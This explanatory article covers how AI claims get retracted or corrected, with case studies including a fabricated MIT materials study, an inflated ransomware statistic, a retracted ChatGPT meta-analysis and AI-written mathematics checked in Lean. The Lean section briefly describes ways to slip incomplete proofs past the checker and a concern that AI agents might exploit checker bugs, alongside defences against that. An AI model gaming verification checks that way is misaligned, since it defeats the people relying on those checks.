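# Retracted and Corrected AI Claims and What They Show About Verification

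## What counts as a retraction or correction of an AI claim?

Companies, universities and independent researchers make public claims about AI in journal articles, conference papers, blog posts, tables of test scores, videos and talks. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the people responsible may retract the work, correct part of it, edit the text or delete it. Scholarly publishing has names and rules for some of these steps, but a large share of AI claims never go through it.

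Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one such case. The page, posted on 13 November 2025, describes how hackers used Claude, the company's AI model, as an agent, meaning a system that works through a long task using software tools, with only occasional human input. The next day Anthropic added a note at the foot of the page saying that it had overstated how fast the system sent requests and had corrected the sentence. No journal had accepted the page, so no journal could retract it. Anthropic itself made the claim, judged the error and decided where to put the note. The note is good by the standards of such notes because it quotes the wrong wording beside the right. Still, anyone who read the page on the first day and never returned to it has the wrong figure.

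### What journals and publishers can do

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) lists four actions open to authors and publishers: withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal. Editors can also issue an expression of concern. Most large publishers take their rules on these actions from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), and nine of the ten publishers in the study are members.

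| Action | Grounds | Who decides | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The author no longer wants the work published | The author asks, before publication | Nothing; the work never enters the record |
| Correction | A minor flaw that leaves the findings standing | The journal | The article, with an erratum or corrigendum |
| Expression of concern | Credible doubts, but inconclusive evidence | The editor | The article, with a warning |
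| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings, or misconduct | The editor, at the request of authors, an institution or readers, or on the editor's own initiative | The article, with a notice that gives the reason |
| Removal | Defamation, breach of privacy, a court order, a serious risk to health | The publisher | At best the title, the authors and a notice |

A retraction does not imply fraud, because COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) list miscalculation and experimental error as grounds alongside invented data. The stated purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The editor makes the final decision and may retract a paper over its authors' objections. *Scientific Misconduct*, the corresponding rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, allows the editor to sign the notice alone. COPE also advises against retracting part of a paper, because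 readers then cannot tell which parts they may still rely on. A paper with one bad table and sound conclusions should therefore get a correction.

An expression of concern warns readers about a paper when an editor has good reason to doubt it but cannot yet settle the matter. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should issue one when a credible concern will take some time, such as several months, to resolve. The outcome can be no change to the paper, a correction, or a retraction. If the doubts remain unresolved, the notice may stay up permanently. One of the grounds listed in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* is that a paper's data were available at publication but no longer are. AI claims can face a similar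 problem when a company retires the model that a paper tested.

Publishers differ widely in how often they issue expressions of concern and how much they explain their retractions. Oppenlaender examined the entries for ten publishers in the Retraction Watch database, a public catalogue of retraction notices. Expressions of concern make up 27.3% of the entries for SAGE, a social-science and medical publisher, but only one of more than ten thousand entries for IEEE, an engineering society and major publisher of computing research. The database lists 10,094 IEEE retractions and tags 9,526 of them as giving limited or no information about the cause.

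The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose library holds much of the conference literature in computing, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Of its 354 recorded retractions, 348 cite compromised peer review, meaning that someone tampered with the process by which other specialists examine a paper before publication. Nearly all of those date from a single episode in 2021. ACM also moves the works it removes into a private archive, so outsiders cannot see what was removed or why. Oppenlaender finds it hard to believe that ACM authors misbehave less than others, since they come from much the same population as other publishers' authors. The lack of a retraction at a computing publisher is therefore weak evidence that an AI paper is sound.

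### Why preprints are different

Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. The main server for computer science is arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that a submission is relevant and meets scholarly standards but do not peer-review it. A preprint therefore lacks the editor on whom COPE's system depends.

In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked arXiv to mark *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) as withdrawn. After an internal review, the university had lost all confidence in the data behind this much-discussed preprint by a former student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university understood that only authors could submit withdrawal requests to arXiv. It contacted arXiv because it had directed the author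 to submit a request and the author had not done so. MIT also suggested that the paper's presence on arXiv might violate the server's code of conduct.

That last point gave arXiv grounds to act. MIT was right that it could not file the request, but arXiv's moderation policy lets administrators withdraw a public paper that breaks the server's rules, even if the author refuses. They withdrew this one later the same month. However, they have no duty to investigate, and the policy is about rule violations, so a paper that is merely wrong can stay up indefinitely if its author won't admit the error.

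"Withdrawal" also has a different meaning on arXiv. At a journal it stops a paper before publication, but on arXiv it happens after the paper is public, when others may already have read and cited it. arXiv never completely removes a paper it has announced, according to *Withdrawing an article*. It adds a new version that shows who withdrew the paper and why, and that has no download. The earlier versions remain available in full, under a banner noting the withdrawal. Authors may not withdraw a paper merely to update it. They post a replacement instead, and arXiv keeps the older text public in that case too (*To replace an article*). Readers can therefore compare the original claims with the current ones, which is harder to do at many journals.

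Other servers make a withdrawal harder to miss. According to *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the biology server bioRxiv stamps a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDF of every earlier version and, since August 2023, has put the word at the front of the title it sends to search engines and indexes. It also accepts a report of fraud from an author's institution as a reason to withdraw, an option MIT did not have. This difference affects how indexes list papers. The entry for Toner-Rodgers on IDEAS, an index of economics papers, repeats the findings in the abstract and gives the paper's status as "revised May 2025".

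### Why authors withdraw papers

Fraud, the concern in a case like MIT's, is only one of the reasons papers are withdrawn. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv between its founding in 1991 and September 2024. They used software to sort the public comments attached to the withdrawals into 100 clusters, then read through the clusters and settled on ten categories of reason. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then assigned each comment to a category. When the researchers checked the model against 1,620 comments they had labelled by hand, it was almost perfect at recognising critical errors but noticeably worse at recognising violations of arXiv policy.

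Critical errors, such as a broken proof or a faulty analysis, are the largest category, with 6,018 withdrawals (about 40%). Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had been absorbed into another publication. Plagiarism accounts for 136 withdrawals and policy violations for 134, together less than 2%.

Going by the reasons people gave, mistakes, unfinished work and duplication therefore explain most withdrawals. But the scheme has no category for fabricated data, and most of the comments come from authors, who have good reason to be vague if they invented results. Even a frank comment could be put in an uninformative category. The researchers, for example, put a test case about a dataset that failed an ethics review under "administrative or legal issues". WithdrarXiv is good evidence that a withdrawal by itself should not raise suspicion of misconduct, but it cannot show how common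 misconduct is.

Authors withdrew 1.3% of papers in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision, compared with 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry, two branches of mathematics. The lower rates don't establish that machine-learning papers contain fewer errors, because withdrawal also depends on the kind of error. A gap in a proof can invalidate a whole paper, and its author can usually be convinced that the gap exists. Whether an experiment overstates an effect is easier to dispute, and its authors can post a version with a weaker claim instead of withdrawing the paper.

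### Claims that no editor oversees

Blog posts, score tables, talks and social-media posts have no equivalent of an editor or server administrator. An informal reversal of a claim made in one of them is called a walk-back, and the record it leaves for later readers depends on whoever made the claim.

The people who maintain score tables probably have the best correction practices. Many claims about AI rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and on a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, maintains a table of this general sort in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its benchmark has about 230 tasks, which would take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each AI model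 typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, where METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

METR updates its table of time horizons in place, and the numbers changed in early 2026 for two different reasons. In January, METR changed the set of tasks it measures with, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53, and gave the results a new version number, as its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) records. In March, it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had included a term that penalised steep curves. The term made every curve a little too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although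 no model had attempted any of the tasks again. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the error, dates the fix and plots the old and new values for every model. Someone who quoted a horizon in February can find out why it no longer matches the table, but only if they know to look for a separate blog post.

Developers publish many of their own scores in a system card, also called a model card, which is a document released with a new model that describes how the developer tested it and the results. These cards can be very long. For one set of results, METR refers readers to page 184 of the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The developer writes and hosts the card and can replace the file, so readers depend on the developer to list changes between editions or on someone else to have kept the old copy.

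News organisations' correction marks can be terse. Olson (2025) criticised an AI claim in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, whose headline now ends in "(Correct)". The tag shows that the column has changed since it first ran, but not which sentence changed. Talks and videos are harder to correct, because a speaker cannot edit what an audience heard, and a correction in the text beneath a video does not appear in clips people have already copied.

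Deletion leaves less of a record than any other form of retraction or correction. The claim that Olson criticised was an October 2025 post by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announcing that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open mathematical problems. The model had actually found existing solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers involved admitted the mistake and that most of the original posts had disappeared. Weil's wording survives because Olson quoted it and because The Decoder ran an image of the claim, credited to a third person. Without such copies, later readers could not check what OpenAI's staff first wrote.

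## How were the withdrawn papers found out?

A withdrawal notice rarely explains how anyone came to doubt the paper. For four cases between 2023 and 2026, there is enough evidence in blog posts, news reports and the papers' own tables to reconstruct how the doubts arose. In each case, an outsider or a student raised concerns before any editor or university office acted.

### The materials company nobody could identify

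In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that an AI tool had made scientists at a large American company much more inventive. According to the paper, the tool proposed recipes for new materials, and the scientists chose which ones to make and test. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The paper also reported that output rose 81% among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third, and that 82% of survey respondents were less satisfied with their work.

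The method looked as strong as the results. Toner-Rodgers said the company had randomly assigned 221 teams, with 1,018 scientists in total, to three groups that received the tool about six months apart, starting in May 2022. He could therefore compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it. Because the order was random, a difference in output should be due to the tool and not to, say, better teams asking for it sooner. He also described 1.6 million entries from the scientists' work logs and a comparison of the new compounds' atomic structures with more than 150,000 known materials. Random assignment guards against many honest mistakes but not against invented data, because someone who makes up the output can also make up the assignment.

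The weak point was his description of the company, which he did not name. Few companies employ a thousand people whose main job is discovering materials, and fewer still would spread them over fields as different as metals and alloys (32% of the scientists), biomaterials (25%), polymers (24%) and ceramics and glasses (19%). In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), a blogger with a background in materials science could find only four plausible candidates (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none was a good match. The blogger also asked why a company would run such a trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student instead of publishing them itself.

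The results were also suspiciously tidy. Nearly every measure moved in a clear direction and reached statistical significance, which is unusual for a trial of something as messy as industrial research. The blogger questioned the measure of how closely each new material resembled known ones. A new alloy and a new polymer would differ from their predecessors by very different amounts, and Toner-Rodgers did not explain how he had put them on one scale. His scores were also distributed much like those in a paper on drugs that he cited. In the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a physicist who works on computational materials science objected that, as far as they knew, nobody would use the same machine-learning tool to design ceramics, glasses and polymers.

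Both critics wrote after MIT had disowned the paper, when such signs are much easier to see. The physicist admitted that he or she had looked at it earlier and taken its findings at face value. In 2024 *Nature*'s news reporter consulted a materials scientist, Robert Palgrave, who publicly questioned the study's methods. A reader pointed out in the comments on The BS Detector that Palgrave still called the paper fascinating and found it impressive that one student had apparently managed the work. Palgrave's knowledge of materials led him to ask good questions about the methods, but not to say that the experiment might never have happened.

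Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, questioned the experiment itself. Dugan and Lahart reconstructed the affair in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, published in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025. Elkan thought the tool was too good for when it was supposedly deployed. The only American materials companies he knew of with as many scientists as the paper described were 3M and Corning, and he thought a company with such valuable software should have been boasting about it. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the two MIT economists who had championed the paper, to question its integrity, and they began to investigate.

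Meanwhile, on 31 January, Corning complained about the domain name corningresearch.com to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that rules on disputes over web addresses. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never answered the complaint, and Corning won control of the domain. Anyone who held it could have sent email that seemed to come from the company. The BS Detector's author guessed that Toner-Rodgers had used it to vouch for his data. That is plausible, but WIPO's finding covered only who had registered the name.

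Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February. On 16 May MIT announced that it had lost confidence in the data, including their provenance (the record of who collected them, where and how). Besides making its request to arXiv, the university contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. By his own account, the paper had passed the first round of peer review with an invitation to revise and resubmit. Acemoglu and Autor said in a joint statement that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

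MIT has never said publicly that Toner-Rodgers invented the data, because privacy law and its own policies prevent it from disclosing the review's findings. In May, he told fellow students that the data came from a real company, that the company had wanted to pull out, and that he had then faked an agreement permitting him to use the data. Both 3M and Corning told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. If his account is true, the data came from some other company that fits the description, and the critics had trouble finding even one. Fabrication is more likely, though the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

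### How a list of names became 80.83%

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues estimated how often criminals use AI in ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. In the summary of their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In the body they made the narrower claim that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) came from "threat actors utilizing AI".

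The narrower claim is only about whether the attackers used AI. The paper labelled some ransomware groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups. It offered no evidence that AI had played any part in a particular attack. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said a group qualified if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". Under that rule, a whole year of a gang's attacks would count as AI-driven if the gang had once asked a chatbot to tidy up an email.

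The paper's own tables are enough to reconstruct the figure. One table lists attacks by year for ten groups, and its 2024 column adds up to 2,811.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-driven |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
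| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** |

The 80.83% is therefore the eight labeled groups' share of the attacks by ten selected groups. It excludes attacks by anyone else. Siegel and colleagues also wrote that the ten groups accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight groups made only about 65% of all attacks, even if every label is correct. But the heading above the ten-group table describes all ten as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

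The headline figure then depends on the labels, and the evidence for them is thin. The footnote for LockBit cites a general overview of the group by the US government's cybersecurity agency, with no indication of which part concerns AI. Without LockBit, the headline figure drops to 52%. The source for Akira is a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. That forecast cannot show that Akira was using AI in 2024. The label for Funksec is better supported, since its source is a security company's research on the group's alleged use of AI, but Funksec made only 74 of the attacks.

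Specialists who track these gangs for a living objected to the paper. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, called it "almost complete nonsense" in a Mastodon thread, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont monitors many of the groups and said they did not use AI. Hutchins, who had tracked many of them professionally, said the same, and added that several groups in the paper had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. The objection about defunct groups probably doesn't affect the 80.83%, because all eight labelled groups have recorded attacks in 2024. It applies better to the older malware that the authors cited as AI-powered ransomware, such as Maze, REvil and Conti. They also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

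MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, a more neutral title and added an editor's note that it had removed references to the working paper. MIT Sloan did not tell readers in either note that the figure was wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* described the removal as temporary. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare, although the paper had already given a measurement to two decimal places.

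Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Two MIT professors sit on Safe Security's board, and the company funds the collaboration, according to the technology news site Techzine. The title page identified two of the authors as Safe Security staff, but the complaint is about the funding and the board seats, and Siegel mentioned neither in the reply that TechRadar quoted. A company that sells protection against cyberattacks gains when customers fear them, which is a reason to check the figure more carefully, but the labels and the arithmetic would be just as weak without the company's funding.

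### Fifty-one studies and one average

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They pooled 51 studies that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who did not. They concluded that ChatGPT had a "large positive" effect on performance and also improved higher-order thinking, as the technology news site Computing reported in *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026).

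"Large" here refers to an effect size. Different studies use different tests, so averaging their raw marks wouldn't make sense. Instead, a meta-analyst divides the gap between the two groups' average marks in each study by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the students' marks spread. If the ChatGPT class averages 78, the other class averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10 marks, the effect size is 0.8. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.8, an average student in the ChatGPT class would outscore about 79% of the other class, if marks follow a bell curve. The analyst then averages the effect sizes across studies, usually giving more weight to more precise ones.

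Dividing by the standard deviation puts the results on one scale, but they may still measure different things. Suppose students in one study use ChatGPT while writing the essay they are graded on, and the effect is 1.6. In another study, students take a test a month later without ChatGPT, and there is no effect. With equal weights, the average is 0.8, a "large" effect that neither study found. The first study measured how much ChatGPT helps with an essay, and the second measured how much students had learned. The scale can also mislead, because a gain of eight marks counts as 0.8 in a mixed class with a standard deviation of 10 but as 1.6 in a selective class where it is 5. Some statistical models allow the true effect to vary between studies, but even their average means little unless the studies measured roughly the same thing.

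Bad studies cause a different problem, because pooling many results tends to cancel out random errors but not shared biases. If most of the studies compare keen volunteers using ChatGPT with an ordinary class, nearly all the results will be off in the same direction. Adding more such studies will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Ilkka Tuomi, chief scientist at the company Meaning Processing, raised the first of these problems on LinkedIn shortly after publication, warning that the analysis seemed to combine incompatible student populations and teaching methods. He added further criticisms in a journal article the same year, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). He wrote that Wang and Fan had used the same method as an earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT and had copied its search terms, including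 the spelling mistakes. He also quickly checked where the 51 studies had been published and found low-quality and possibly predatory journals. Predatory journals charge authors a fee and do little or no real review.

The dates were another warning sign. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh and saw the paper within a day or two of publication, doubted that researchers could have designed, run, written up and published dozens of good studies so soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The 51 studies came out between November 2022 and February 2025. Tuomi estimated that a decent study takes many months to set up and usually a year or more to publish, which makes the earliest ones very hard to believe. The argument is weaker for studies from late 2024 and doesn't show which studies were bad, but it is a good reason to read a few of them before trusting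 the average.

Springer Nature retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions, and says the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. It does not specify the discrepancies. They might be numbers that fail to match the underlying studies, which would be a different fault from the ones Tuomi described, so the retraction does not prove that the critics were right on every point. It also does not show that ChatGPT does nothing for students, and whether it helps them remains roughly as uncertain as it was before May 2025.

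### GPT-4's perfect score

In June 2023 a preprint called *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* spread quickly on Twitter. Its authors had collected questions from MIT courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS), and reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could correctly answer every question in their test set. People shared this as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum". To reach that score, the authors had tried a series of prompts on each question, some containing worked examples, and had used GPT-4 itself to mark the answers. They also said they had reviewed the questions by hand.

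Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students in or about to enter their final year, found the paper on the morning of Friday 16 June. They doubted its method within an hour and its questions within two. Some questions could not be answered because they left out necessary information. The perfect score was therefore a sign that something had gone wrong, since no one could honestly get full marks on such a test.

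The students traced the score to two further faults. First, some of the worked examples given to GPT-4 were so close to the question under test that they gave away the solution. This is a form of contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can access during the test. Second, when GPT-4, as grader, rejected one of its own answers, the procedure let it try again with a different prompt. These retries use the answer key to decide when to stop, which a student in an exam cannot do. They also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in five, and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives only wrong answers has a 67% chance of having one accepted within five tries.

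Chowdhuri and colleagues posted their critique with code for repeating their tests. They ran GPT-4 again on the questions alone, without worked examples, and marked the answers by hand, with help from PhD-level volunteers who had contacted them. They put the marks in a public spreadsheet where anyone could suggest corrections. Of the first 96 answers they marked, about a third of the set, roughly 58% were correct and 32% were wrong. Each of the rest was either mostly correct or a response to an invalid question.

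The students had not finished marking or double-checked their grades, so 58% is a provisional score for GPT-4, though people sometimes treat it as the real one. Even if the 96 questions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The students had also removed the extra prompts, so the figure doesn't measure what the original method would have scored with its faults fixed. It comes from a 2023 model and doesn't show what current models can do with the same coursework.

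On 24 June three MIT professors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement on the paper, and the students linked to it at the top of their critique. Several of the paper's authors were undergraduates. Chowdhuri and colleagues argued that it would be wrong to hold them accountable, and that responsibility lay with the senior researchers who supervised the work.

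### What it took to check them

The ransomware figure was the easiest to check, since anyone with the paper and a calculator could work out where 2,811 came from and follow the footnote on Akira. A specialist had to point out that the labels were false as well as unsupported. Readers of the ChatGPT meta-analysis could compare the listed studies' publication dates with ChatGPT's launch date and look up their journals.

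The Toner-Rodgers paper also had an error that readers could have caught. Toner-Rodgers tabulated the characteristics of the three groups of scientists to show that they were alike before they got the tool. Metals specialists made up 34% of each of the first two groups but only 20% of the third. The table gives the largest "normalised difference" between any two groups on this measure as 0.04. That statistic is the gap between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. The standard deviation of a quantity that runs from 0 to 1 cannot be much more than 0.5, so a gap of 0.14 must produce a normalised difference of about 0.28 or higher, several times the printed figure. But honest papers also contain slips like this, and an editor who noticed it would most likely have asked for a corrected table.

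Checking GPT-4's perfect score took more than reading the paper. The students could reject it within hours because the authors had published their questions, and they could measure performance themselves because they had access to GPT-4. Checking the meta-analysis to the same standard would mean going back to the 51 studies and recalculating each effect size. Outsiders did not know which company to ask for Toner-Rodgers's data, but Dugan and Lahart found differences between drafts of his paper. In April 2024, Toner-Rodgers wrote that the scientists worked in 421 teams, and by September the number was 221. The share of idea generation that he credited to AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. A change in which teams he included could explain some of this, but anyone who read both drafts had reason to ask. Autor would not say whether he had seen the earlier draft, but told the reporters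 that "these are legitimate questions".

Readers could not tell from the paper alone whether the experiment had taken place. But MIT could question its own student, WIPO could find out who had registered a domain, and 3M and Corning could check their own records. Springer Nature's editor could also demand an explanation from Wang and Fan, and recorded in the notice that they did not reply. Institutions don't have to share what they learn, though, and MIT's evidence remains confidential. The university's economics professors have since discussed raising the standard for graduate students' papers, including by examining the raw data.

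## What happened when AI-written mathematics was checked?

Mathematical claims should be the easiest AI claims to check, because a reader with enough skill and time can confirm or reject a proof without access to confidential data. Companies have announced hundreds of AI-written results since late 2025, and mathematicians have objected to some of them. A few of the proofs were wrong. Others were correct, but someone had published the result or its main idea years earlier. Sometimes a computer had checked a proof, but of a narrower theorem than the one in the paper.

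### Answers that already existed

Weil's deleted post of October 2025 was wrong about the history of mathematics, not the mathematics. It described the ten Erdős problems as "previously unsolved" and also credited GPT-5 with progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and he marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it.

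Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the solutions already existed, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. He also explained what "open" meant on his site. He didn't need to find an error in any proof, since Weil's claim would be false even if all ten solutions were correct. Weil could truthfully have announced that GPT-5 had found solutions the site's own curator had missed, which is useful. AI systems have since solved problems that really were open, so Weil's mistake was a poor reason to dismiss the next claim.

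OpenAI made a similar mistake at the start of August 2026, when it announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. It said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper disagreed about two of the most exciting results.

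One of the two results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. He called this research misconduct. For the other result, Astra found a group (a mathematical object that describes symmetry, among other things) that simpler groups can't closely approximate, which settles whether every group can be approximated this way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge pointed out that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so mathematicians had made progress on the problem in the previous decade. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the publicity.

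Neither complaint casts doubt on the theorems. OpenAI had published versions of the results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but this check doesn't show who thought of a step first. OpenAI promised small updates to the paper and replaced the "no progress" wording with language that Scientific American describes only as more accurate.

Reports of the cost also conflicted. The magazine gave $2,000 as the total, while Willison reported a limit of $2,000 for each problem, which could make the total nearly ten times as high. He also asked how many problems OpenAI had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted for a much larger release in October. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers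 as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one in eleven.

### Proofs that broke

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted the model's attempts on 14 February 2026. OpenAI initially thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but by 20 February, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it had concluded that the attempt was wrong (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It thought at least five other attempts had a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review.

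Six days was enough to reject one proof but not to settle the rest, even though the people who set the problems knew the solutions. The proofs were long arguments in specialised fields, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a reader had to follow each one to the end. The attempts also do not show what the model could do alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI said the process was not as clean as it would want in a controlled evaluation.

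The October release was far larger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

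金融界 does not report who found the sign error, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or an outside reader caught it. None of the three retracted papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. The post, dated 12 November, still gives the number of retracted papers as three. That number is not an estimate of the error rate, because even a month's reading covers only a small part of the 722 papers.

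### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, all the way down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Producing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how tightly spheres can be packed in three dimensions, took about 20 years of human work and ran to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

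Someone first states the theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Next, a person or an AI model writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If a sign error invalidates the argument, the kernel rejects the step where it occurs, and the author has to repair the proof or find another route.

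There are two ways to get past this process without a complete proof. An author can type the word "sorry" in place of an argument, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning. Mathematicians often do this to sketch a proof before filling in the details. An author can also declare an extra axiom, a statement that Lean assumes without proof, and that axiom can be the theorem itself. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every assumption on which a theorem depends, including any "sorry". A clean proof needs at most three standard axioms. In a February 2026 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), one person described rejecting AI-written proofs that contained any of 19 banned terms. Another participant, Johan Commelin, suggested Comparator, the recommended tool for checking AI-generated proofs. It compares the theorem in the submitted code with a separate, trusted copy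 of the statement and checks the axioms.

The kernel can have bugs. They were rare for years, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof checkers, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in all of them. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

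### What Lean leaves to people

Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intends. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

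A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the author restricts the theorem to positive numbers but adds the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and the proof takes a line or two. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and someone who saw only the title and the word "verified" would think that a famous theorem had been proved. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on using Lean to evaluate written proofs, lists several such errors in AI translations, which may add or omit conditions, reverse an implication, weaken the conclusion, or substitute a different statement that can be proved.

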